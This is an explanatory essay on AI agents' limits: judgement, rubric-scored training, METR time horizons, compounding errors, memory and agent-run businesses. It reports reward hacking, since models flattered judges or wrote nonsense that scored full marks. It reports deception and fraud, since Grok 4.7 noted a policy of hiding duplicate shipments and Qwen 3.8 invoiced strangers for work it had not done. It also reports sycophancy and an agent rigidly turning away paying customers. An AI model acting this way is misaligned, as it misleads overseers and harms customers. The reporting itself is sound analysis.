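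In a November rerun, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), two newer models scored near chance and one below it. With 92 pairs, a score slightly below half can easily be bad luck, so the rerun does not show that judgement is getting worse, but it is evidence against the idea that judgement improves automatically as models get better at code. METR's result on its evaluation-design task supports that idea, and the two results are hard to reconcile. Designing an evaluation for AI systems is perhaps closer to the programming work that labs train on, while choosing between proposals depends on predicting which research will matter.

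Performance on ordinary work is also lower than the best-known tests suggest. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that forecasts based on METR's tests overstated by a factor of 33 the length of internal OpenAI tasks that the company's models could complete 80 percent of the time. One possible reason is that employees' tasks require more judgement, but employees also leave out context, as the wholesaler's manager did, and a model may fail because nobody gave it a fact it needed.

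### Scoring guides and model judges

Developers do not have to hope that judgement carries over from checkable tasks. They can try to score it. An expert, or a language model working from an expert's answer, writes a scoring guide, often called a rubric, and a second model acts as judge, marking each attempt against it. The marks then serve as rewards in the usual way. For the page of explanation, the guide might look like this:

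| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| The main cause has support in the records | 5 |
| The page mentions the missing data from one branch | 3 |
| The text fits on one page | 1 |

The reward is the weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight of 9. A page that names a supported cause and fits, but doesn't mention the missing data, gets 6/9, or 0.67. A page that mentions the missing data and fits, but guesses at the cause, gets 4/9, or 0.44. The model can learn from the difference between these scores, as it can with other partial scores.

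Training with marking guides can work well. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own guide. On HealthBench, a test of realistic health conversations, it scored up to about 30 percent higher, in relative terms, than a model trained with a judge that gave an overall mark without a guide. In the best version, the judge received the whole guide and gave one mark overall instead of adding up marks for each item. This fits with what Mazeika and colleagues found about checklists for freelance work. However, HealthBench also uses written criteria and a model judge, so part of the gain may come from learning to satisfy that style of marking.

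Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) gathered more than 10,000 scoring guides for *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. Training on about 5,000 examples raised their model's average on open-ended tests by 5.2 percentage points, with the clearest gains in the humanities. Early in training, the model also learned to please the judge by opening its answers with praise for the question or adding flattering assessments of its own work. The researchers wrote further rules against this, which helped, but they could do so only after noticing the habit.

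A model can also exploit a judge by writing nonsense. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described a training run in which a model suddenly appeared to get perfect marks in mathematics. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into strings of meaningless letters. Such text had not appeared in the judge's own training, and the judge happened to give it full marks. Developers can add these examples to the judge's training, but Karpathy expected each new judge to have other weaknesses.

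Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large model as a stand-in for human opinion and trained cheaper judges to imitate it. As they trained a language model against a cheap judge, the cheap judge's score kept rising, while the stand-in's score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the stand-in's score followed

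*d* × (*α* − *β* ln *d*)

where *d* measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point. The constant *α* reflects how much the cheap judge initially helps, and *β* how fast its errors take over. The score peaks at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1), and training beyond that point makes the work worse even though the reward continues to improve. Larger judges delayed the peak.

Extra training can make an agent's work worse if the judge is flawed. In mathematics, it eventually stops helping much, but a correct answer remains correct. An agent trained against the guide above might list six possible causes, each with an email to support it, so that the judge can always find a supported one. The manager still wouldn't know which cause mattered. People therefore have to keep comparing the judge's marks with their own, which is slow when the quality of a decision becomes clear only after months,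 or, as may happen in systems architecture design, after years.

### The dispute over generalisation

In a May 2025 interview with Patel, Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken argued that current methods could automate most white-collar work, given enough data of the right kind, even if algorithms stopped improving. Collecting data on each job would be expensive, but they argued that salaries for such work are so large that a company would gain even if it had to collect the data task by task. Bricken expected this automation within five years. Their argument does not depend on training in accounting making a model better at marketing, because someone can collect the marketing data too.

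Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil at Mechanize expect reinforcement learning to produce agents that pick up new tasks more easily once developers use thousands of varied training environments instead of a narrow set. They compare this to the change GPT-3 brought to language models. Before GPT-3, developers usually trained a language model separately for each task, but GPT-3 learned from such a wide range of text that it could pick up many new tasks from a few examples. If Barnett and his colleagues are right, agents do poorly on untrained work partly because their training has had so little variety so far.

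In the October 2025 interview, Karpathy doubted reinforcement learning because it gives good and bad steps in an attempt the same credit, whereas a person would think over which parts had worked. Karpathy also considers programming unusually well suited to these agents, because the work is already text and programmers have spent decades building tools to inspect and test it. Slides, for example, have no equivalent tools.

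The OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued in a November 2025 interview with Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes the best in the field with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first, with even more practice. Developers may have made this worse by choosing training tasks that look like well-known tests, which would explain why a model can do brilliantly on a test but bring back an earlier bug when a user asks it to fix another.

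The evidence from 2026 does not settle this. Karpathy and Sutskever would predict the gap between checkable work and judgement, but METR's ratings for evaluation design have risen faster than either man's arguments suggest. Douglas and Bricken could also be right about automation even if Sutskever is right about generalisation. Poor generalisation makes automation more expensive, since each job needs its own data, but it only prevents automation where nobody can collect that data or score the work reliably. For most office jobs, whether people can do both seems to be the more important disagreement, and the optimists have said less about it than about the cost.

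An experiment could test which of these views is right. A lab would train similar models on tasks from 10, 100 and 1,000 occupations, with the same amount of computing for each, then test them on an occupation that none had practised. Professionals in that occupation would judge the work without knowing which model produced it. If their approval rose steadily with the number of occupations in training, that would be good evidence for Mechanize's view. If approval stayed flat, labs would need data for nearly every job, which Douglas and Bricken are prepared to accept.

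Testing their claim would take a second experiment, in an occupation with plenty of data and expert scoring. The lab would keep training the agent and regularly ask professionals who had no part in the scoring to judge its work. If the grader's scores kept rising after the professionals' approval had levelled off well below the human standard, and better graders did not help, more data of the same kind would not be enough to automate that job.

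## Why long tasks fail, and how task length is measured

An agent can be good at every step of an assignment and still fail most of the time, because one uncorrected mistake may spoil the result. Longer assignments create more opportunities for such mistakes.

### How small errors compound

Suppose an agent has the same chance *e* of making a fatal error at every step, and that one error has no effect on the next. Its chance of completing *n* steps is

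success = (1 − *e*)^*n*

Building the wholesaler's morning reporting system might take 300 steps. If an agent succeeds 20 percent of the time, the formula implies an error rate of about 0.5 percent per step. To succeed 90 percent of the time, the agent would have to lower that rate to about 0.035 percent, roughly a fifteenth of what it was.

| Fatal errors per step | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 300 steps |
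|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 90 percent | 37 percent | 5 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 95 percent | 61 percent | 22 percent |
| 0.035 percent | 99.7 percent | 97 percent | 90 percent |

A buyer who tries two agents on ten-step tasks would hardly notice the difference between the last two rows.

The formula leaves out several things, most importantly that agents can recover from mistakes. An agent that mistypes a column name gets an error message and tries again, so *e* should count only the errors that the agent never repairs. If it goes wrong in 5 percent of steps but repairs 90 percent of its mistakes, *e* is 0.5 percent. At the same mistake rate, it would have to repair 99.3 percent of its mistakes to reach 90 percent success over 300 steps. Repairing a mistake is much harder when it produces no error message, as when a sales total includes cancelled orders but looks normal.

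Agents have become better at recovering from failed actions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) examines failed attempts by two older OpenAI models. GPT-4 failed because it repeated an unsuccessful action in 12 of its 31 failures, compared with only 2 of 32 for o1. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, although o1 was also failing at harder tasks.

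The formula also treats every assignment as equally difficult. An agent with a 20 percent success rate might complete the same fifth of its assignments on every attempt and always fail the rest. In that case, cutting each assignment in half would help less than the formula predicts.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

The number of steps in a task depends on the agent and its scaffold, so METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50 percent.

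METR begins with tasks that a program can score. The original set had 170 tasks, which took people between one second and 30 hours. For example, picking a shell script out of four file names takes three seconds, and speeding up a program for testing share trades takes eight hours. In January, METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks, including 31 that take eight hours or more.

Skilled professionals then do the tasks while being timed. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five. If a task has no usable time, a researcher or outside expert estimates one.

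The agent attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50 percent horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In March 2026, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon at 12 hours and its 80 percent horizon at just over one hour. On the curve that fits both estimates, the model would complete nearly 70 percent of three-hour tasks and just over 30 percent of 48-hour tasks.

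Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, which was about seven months for models released between 2019 and early 2025.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons would reach a working month of 167 hours around September 2027. Kwa and colleagues had used the slower trend to forecast that this would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

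A 27-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 27 hours. It is not a measure of how long the agent can work unattended, and agents usually finish much faster than people do.

### Whose hours, and which tasks

Most of METR's tasks involve software, and horizons in other kinds of work can be very different. A follow-up study found similar horizons in mathematics, but METR (2026) reported that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Those ratios predate the current models, but they are still a reason not to apply the 27-hour figure to an agent that has to click through the wholesaler's accounting program.

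The figure also depends on what the person already knows. METR's professionals have relevant skills but are new to the particular task. When Kwa and colleagues tested some repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' success matched the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. If the same ratio held for office work, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take the wholesaler's own analyst about 1.5 to 5.5 hours.

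Many of the human times are uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that experts estimated the times for 29 percent of the 228 tasks because METR had no valid measurement. METR estimates that 80 percent of these guesses fall within a factor of four of the true length. When times are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be overestimates. METR's rough correction for this lowered the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, with a plausible range from no change to a 60 percent reduction.

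The resulting intervals are wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally, because the set contained few very long tasks and the model could already do most of the tasks in it. A few tasks can also change the estimate substantially. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because this removed a few research-engineering tasks at which the model happened to excel.

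*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on 29 November, found that these problems affect the trend much less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results, and doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two workers would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that doubles every horizon leaves the trend's slope unchanged, but an error that grows with task length would change it. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible source of such an error, that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals.

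Even with a steady doubling time, some doublings of the time horizon are bigger improvements than others. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each task from the results of 26 AI models and found that it hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The trend's future is also uncertain. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable models to METR's data about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly.

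The sharpest criticism concerns the tasks. After Transformer published *Against the METR graph*, its author argued in a reply there that similar trends on other tests offer little support for METR's, because those tests share the same faults: guessed human times, unrealistic tasks and labs that train aggressively for them. Kwa and colleagues found that models performed worse on messier tasks of the same length, such as those with limited resources or changing conditions. But performance improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks, which suggests that messiness delays progress more than it stops it.

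### From half the time to nearly every time

A firm would seldom deliver a report with only a 50 percent chance of being right. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a way to estimate how much shorter tasks must be for agents to succeed more often. It assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. The 50 percent horizon would then work like the half-life of a radioactive material, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work would have a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work.

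If *T* is the 50 percent horizon, the horizon for a success rate *p* is

*T* × ln *p* / ln 0.5

For a 27-hour horizon, this gives about 8.7 hours at 80 percent success and 23 minutes at 99 percent. Each additional nine, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, divides the horizon by about ten.

The measured 80 percent horizons are mostly shorter than this rule predicts. The rule puts them at 32 percent of the 50 percent horizon, but across the models in the original study they were four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizons, and for Opus 4.6 the 80 percent horizon was more than ten times shorter. The rule fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet fairly well. Its original figures were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, or 25 percent, and later figures quoted in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) are 20 and 55 minutes, or 36 percent.

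Part of the gap between Opus 4.6's 50 and 80 percent horizons comes from the curve METR fits. The model occasionally failed very easy tasks, which made the curve fall more gently. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours, but its 50 percent horizon, the headline number, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the results were better. The 50 percent horizon was then about four times the 80 percent horizon. At that ratio, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours would have an 80 percent horizon of six or seven hours, compared with little more than two hours at Opus 4.6's original ratio.

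Hamilton (2026) tested whether the failure rate really is constant. He used a slightly more flexible formula:

success = 0.5^((*t* / *T*)^*k*)

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's constant-rate model. When *k* is below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. The value of *k* was below 1 for every AI model Hamilton examined, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and was about 0.37 for people. Newer models had much lower failure rates overall but no clear improvement in *k*. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that the constant rate was probably wrong and put the typical value of *k* at about 0.6.

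| Success rate | Horizon with a constant failure rate | Horizon with *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80 percent | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90 percent | 4.1 hours | 70 minutes |
| 99 percent | 23 minutes | 84 seconds |

The falling failure rate makes the 99 percent horizon shorter than a constant rate would, because more of the failures occur early. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 99 percent horizon would reach 27 hours in about 22 months under a constant rate and in about three years with *k* at 0.6.

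Hamilton suggested that people have a lower *k* because they correct their errors better. That is plausible, but mixing tasks of unequal difficulty also lowers *k*. The agent fails the hard tasks early, so most of the remaining attempts are on easy ones, and the average failure rate falls even if the agent never corrects an error. The human figure also mixes people of unequal skill, which could lower *k* in the same way.

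Nobody can yet say which curve is right at high success rates. Hamilton's formula and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Ord calculates that METR's gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times as long as Hamilton's. METR estimates that measuring such horizons would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2 percent of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect agent could not reach 99 percent success.

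Some companies have measured 80 percent horizons on their own work, and these are far shorter than METR's tests suggest. Naam extrapolated from those tests to an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model in early September, 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its internal tasks and 177 times Google's. These ratios put OpenAI's horizon at about 12 minutes and Google's at about 9. Naam's extrapolation is probably several times too high, since 27 hours is the *50* percent horizon that METR measured in November. But even an 80 percent horizon of 4 hours would be 20 times OpenAI's figure, so most of the gap would remain.

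### When longer projects are no harder

All these calculations assume that tasks that take people longer are harder for an agent. The Center for AI Safety found no such pattern in the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. It grouped the projects by how long the professionals had taken, and the models' success rates were flat or rose slightly as the hours increased.

Whether a model can complete a task seems to depend more on the kind of work than on how long it takes a person. Transcribing a piece of music or playtesting a real-time game can be quick for a skilled person but beyond current models. Those models can finish some digital art or programming in minutes that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety concluded that time horizons are a poor measure of performance across this mix of work, though they may be accurate within a field such as programming. METR points to an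 exception within programming, OpenAI's SWE-Lancer test of freelance jobs, in which a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed, even though price is a reasonable stand-in for the hours required.

A modest decline could be hard to detect in that comparison, because the best model, Fable 5, completed 15.8 percent of the projects to a professional standard, which leaves few successes in each group. A decline might also be hidden if longer projects are harder than shorter ones of the same kind, but more often belong to the kinds that models do well.

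The finding still makes it risky to predict the automation of remote work from METR's trend. Opus 4.6 completed 4.17 percent of the projects on the index, although a simple comparison of its 12-hour horizon with the 11.5 hours a professional took on the median project would suggest about half. The wholesaler would get better evidence from an agent's record on similar sales reports than from the number of hours its own analyst spends on one.

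### What makes agents fail

An agent may fail a long task because it plans badly or because it carries out a good plan badly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested execution without planning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, told them at every turn which words to look up, and asked them to keep a running total. Small models could do a single turn almost perfectly but lost the correct total much sooner than large models did, which shows that some failures on long tasks come from execution alone.

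The researchers also planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes a model's history contained, the more likely the model was to make a new one. Using a larger model did not solve this problem, but letting the model reason before answering largely did. With reasoning turned on, the accuracy of Qwen3, a family of open models, stayed fairly stable at the hundredth turn.

This is the opposite of a failure rate that falls as the task goes on, but the two findings are compatible. Programming often produces error messages that let an agent repair a mistake, while the running total gave the models no such feedback. Office work provides feedback on some mistakes but not others. A broken database query is obvious, but an agent that has assigned two customers to the wrong region might then write an explanation that fits the wrong figures.

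Asking the agent to check its own work is an obvious remedy, but *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that models prompted to reconsider may replace correct answers with wrong ones. A test of self-correction therefore has to count the correct answers that the model makes wrong as well as the errors it fixes.

*The Hot Mess of AI* divides a model's error into bias, which is the systematic part, and variance, which comes from inconsistency between attempts:

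error = bias² + variance

In the experiments, which included science questions and programming tasks, variance made up a larger share of the error as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent on easy tasks but not reliably so on hard ones. Variance's share can rise just because bias has fallen, so these results do not show that better models are less reliable. They suggest that many failures on long tasks are random and that a second attempt might avoid them.

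Averaging or voting over several attempts reduces this kind of error. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave each move to a new call to a small language model, which received only the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one. They repeated the call until one answer led the others by three votes, and discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format. The system made every move correctly.

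If each answer is correct with probability *p*, errors are independent and all the wrong answers agree with each other, the correct answer wins by *k* votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)

This *k* is unrelated to Hamilton's. Suppose 0.2 percent of answers are wrong. Without voting, the chance of making a million moves without an error is practically zero. Requiring a lead of two votes raises it to between 1 and 2 percent, and a lead of three raises it to about 99 percent. A lead of three requires at least three calls per move, or more than three million in all.

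Parts of the sales report could be done this way. For example, several separate model calls could read the amount on a scanned invoice, and a program could accept an answer once it was three votes ahead. But most office work is harder to split. Each position in the puzzle contains everything the model needs for the next move, whereas the correct regional total depends on an email that the agent may have read an hour earlier. A program can also tell at once whether two moves are identical, but explanations of a fall in sales are harder to compare, because two correct ones can use different words and two that name the same cause can both be wrong. The agent also can't send the managers several versions of the report to see which one they accept.

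Voting also makes shared mistakes worse. If 60 percent of the calls choose the draft targets because the file is newer, the draft wins about 77 percent of votes that require a lead of three, and more calls would make the wrong answer look more certain.

The puzzle also came with a known method that divides it into tiny, equal moves. Somebody has to work out how to divide an office assignment, and a mistake in that division affects every later step. In systems architecture design, choosing the parts and how they connect is most of the work, so an agent would have to do much of the architect's job before it had any small steps to vote on.

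## Memory and learning a job over weeks

A model changes during training but not during ordinary use. If a manager corrects the agent's June report, the correction stays in the context window and can affect the rest of that session. It can improve the July report only if the scaffold stores it and gives it to the model again. Even if it writes well, an agent that starts from nothing every month is a poor replacement for an analyst who remembers a year of corrections.

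### When work outgrows the context window

A month of emails, query results and abandoned drafts can exceed a model's context window. Models have also tended to lose track of details within the window as it fills, though this has improved quickly. In one test, a model has to find one of eight similar passages hidden in a long conversation. With conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens, GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3 percent, against 73.8 percent for its predecessor, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). But the model is told what to look for in this test, whereas an agent writing a July report has to realise for itself that an email from March matters.

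Once the window is full, the scaffold has to remove something or start again.

| Method | What can go missing | How the wholesaler would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the oldest messages | Everything before the cut-off | The agent asks again which targets finance approved |
| Summarise the history | Reasons and exceptions | The agent retries a database fix that failed last week |
| Keep written notes | Whatever did not seem important at the time | The report includes a customer the manager had asked in passing to leave out |
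| Keep a searchable record | Nothing, but the agent may not think to search | The September report breaks a rule that is on file from March |
| Start a fresh session with a handover | Whatever the handover leaves out | The new session redesigns a layout the manager had approved |

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026 and put an agent called Mona in charge. *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for the tiny café, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed the ordering problems to the limited context window, because the agent forgets old orders once they drop out of it. Forgetting old orders explains the surplus first-aid kits better than it explains the tomatoes, which the café had no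 use for in the first place.

Summaries lose information more gradually. Suppose an agent summarises its history once every working day, or about 20 times a month, and each summary has a 95 percent chance of keeping the reason a fix failed. The chance that the reason survives the month is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. Even at 99 percent per summary, the chance is only 82 percent.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used to rely on such summaries, and OpenAI acknowledges that a summary can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves. With Astra, Codex can keep notes that carry over from one context window to the next. It can also search the original messages in earlier windows for details the notes omit, such as a test result. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental option and planned to make it the default within weeks, but its announcement includes no measurement of how much the notes help.

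*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of the same model in an ordinary scaffold and in one that starts a fresh session for each part of a task. In the second, one copy of the model keeps a record of finished and unfinished work and chooses the next subtask. Another copy does the subtask in a fresh session, which the scaffold then discards. A read-only copy inspects the result, and the record changes only if the inspection supports the change. In the sales report, the cancelled orders would count as removed only after this copy had inspected the spreadsheet.

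| Test | Model | Ordinary scaffold | Fresh sessions and inspected record |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench, tasks that mix screen and command line | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8 percent | 80.7 percent |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7 percent | 77.2 percent |
| OSWorld 2.0, desktop tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8 percent | 8.3 percent |
| Part of OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.0 percent | 34.3 percent |

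The WeaveBench gain is large. On OSWorld, Qwen went from completing three of 108 tasks to completing nine. Better memory probably isn't the only cause, because the new scaffold also adds an independent check, which would help even an agent that remembered everything. Each task is also a single piece of work, so the results are only indirect evidence about remembering a job for months.

### Storing facts and getting better at a job

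Notes work well for facts such as the wholesaler's rule on refunds. But an experienced analyst also learns which emails deserve attention and when to doubt a total that passes every check. An agent with perfect notes on eleven reports could still write the twelfth with no better judgement than it had on the first.

An agent's notes can improve its judgement, for example by recording that the manager cares more about lost customers than about order sizes. They can also preserve bad habits. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a simulated business in which Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

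Dwarkesh Patel has argued since June 2025 that people are valuable at work largely because they learn on the job, and that models will not replace most white-collar workers until they can do the same. A manager can tell a new analyst that the important part of a report comes too late, and the analyst will improve over the following months. The manager can also keep rewriting a model's instructions, but Patel finds that this produces nothing like a human employee's improvement.

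Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, notes that AI labs pay for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this approach would be doomed if the labs were close to a model that learned as people do. The argument is weak for common skills, because even a fast learner is more useful if it already knows Excel, and a lab has to teach Excel only once for all copies of the model to know it. The argument is stronger for the wholesaler's own habits, since no lab is likely to build an environment for those.

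Patel is much more optimistic about the long run, because copies of a model could pool what each had learned in a different job. He expects early versions of this ability to be flawed, and returns to diminish as more copies do the same work.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied that Patel had described a systems problem rather than a learning problem. Lambert agreed that language models were hopeless at continual learning without better memory features, but expected context management to improve in 2026. Companies can also retrain models periodically. For example, a legal AI company could train a general model further on legal work, and a law firm could then train that version on its own documents.

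Leading AI researchers are divided too. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever sided with Patel, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning is easier than it seems. Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The notes and search that OpenAI announced in September would probably satisfy Lambert but not Patel, because the model itself still doesn't learn.

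*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, a September 2026 reply from the research organisation Forethought, considers the objection that AI needs millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought answers that a learning algorithm that needed far fewer examples would remove this obstacle. Forethought thus largely concedes Patel's description of current models and leaves open how soon somebody will find such an algorithm.

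Lambert's reply seems mostly right for the sales report, because nearly everything missing from the manager's brief would fit on a page of rules. But a systems architect's sense of which database will cause trouble in two years is much harder to write down.

### Changing the model after deployment

Developers can also change a model's weights, the numbers inside it, after people have begun using it. They might collect corrected reports and train the model on them every few weeks. A complete retrained model for every customer would be expensive to store and run, so developers often train an adapter, which is a small addition to the original weights:

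*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

Suppose *W* is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096, the developers train only 131,072 numbers, less than 1 percent as many. They can also remove the adapter if the results are bad.

One obstacle is forgetting. Training on sales reports can make a model worse at stock planning, because the model uses the same weights for both. Developers reduce the damage by mixing older examples into the new training, so they have to keep those examples. An adapter leaves the original weights intact, but it can still make the model worse at other work while it is switched on.

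Feedback is another problem. A monthly report that the manager simply accepts or rejects provides at most 12 bits of information a year. Group-relative training also needs several attempts at the same report, and the manager wants only one. A manager who doesn't reply may be satisfied or may not have read the report. People also sometimes reward the wrong things. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users, and later explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

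Training on the wholesaler's old reports creates a privacy problem because it could put customers' discounts into the model's weights. The firm can delete a file or restrict who opens it, but it cannot easily remove one fact from a model. Patel's long-run optimism rests on pooling lessons between firms, which would make the problem worse because competitors would use a model trained partly on the wholesaler's data.

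Every change to the weights also makes earlier tests less informative. If the agent updated its weights every night, a firm that wanted the same assurance would have to retest it after each update. Notes can change behaviour too, but the manager can read them and delete a bad line.

### Businesses that agents have run

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is the successor to the vending machine test in which Backlund and Petersson saw models break down in early 2025. It gives an agent $500 and a vending machine to run for one simulated year. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. The agent has tools for notes and reminders, which it needs because a run produces 60 to 100 million tokens.

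The best models now keep using their tools at a steady rate all year. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times as much. Staying coherent for a year is therefore not enough to run the business well, and steady performance isn't evidence of learning.

General ability is a poor guide to these results. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 to Astra's 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of ability, but made $5,422 from the vending machine. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 and cost $104 per run, compared with $810 for Astra. After those costs, Sol's and Astra's earnings are less than $400 apart.

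Agents have done worse with real businesses. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Andon Labs' experience, reports that the early agent gave away goods, turned down profitable deals and hallucinated that it had a body. Futurism reports that in a separate trial in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, an agent with $1,000 bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish and went broke. But by the end of 2025, the best models could run a real vending machine at a profit.

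Andon Labs then opened a shop in San Francisco and the café in Stockholm, both in April 2026, and both were still losing money in September. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that running the model often cost as much as the day's revenue or more. These losses are weak evidence about the agent's memory, because a human owner with that few customers and the same rent and wages might also lose money.

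Two shorter trials tested whether agents could start a business. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven models that each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had not done, and Muse paused itself for over 40 hours in a row.

Newer models did somewhat better in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which began on 30 November. Three models started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business and 77 hours to make a profit. All 15 businesses lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203 per business, mainly on advertising. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing and lost only $89. It applied a 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away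 paying customers. Three days is too short to test learning over weeks, and a new business run by people might not make a profit in that time either.

The best models have largely overcome the breakdowns of 2025, at least in simulation and when they have tools for taking notes. The café's repeated orders suggest that forgetting still causes trouble in real use. Models also still struggle to find customers and to judge when to follow a rule literally, and better memory alone probably won't fix either problem.

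### Signs that an agent is learning the job

A manager can begin by logging every correction and counting repeated corrections separately from new ones. The total alone is less informative, because a drop from ten corrections in the January report to two in the June report could mean that the agent improved, that June was an easy month, or that the manager stopped reading closely. Good notes should bring repeated corrections close to zero within a month or two. If the agent is getting better at the job, it should also make fewer new mistakes, even in months when something unusual happens.

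The agent should apply a lesson to cases that the manager never mentioned. Suppose the manager explained in June that a customer's orders count towards the old region until the day the customer moves, and in mid-September a salesperson changes branches. An agent that has learned the principle splits the sales by date, or asks whether it should. One that has only stored the June rule may credit all of September's sales to the new branch.

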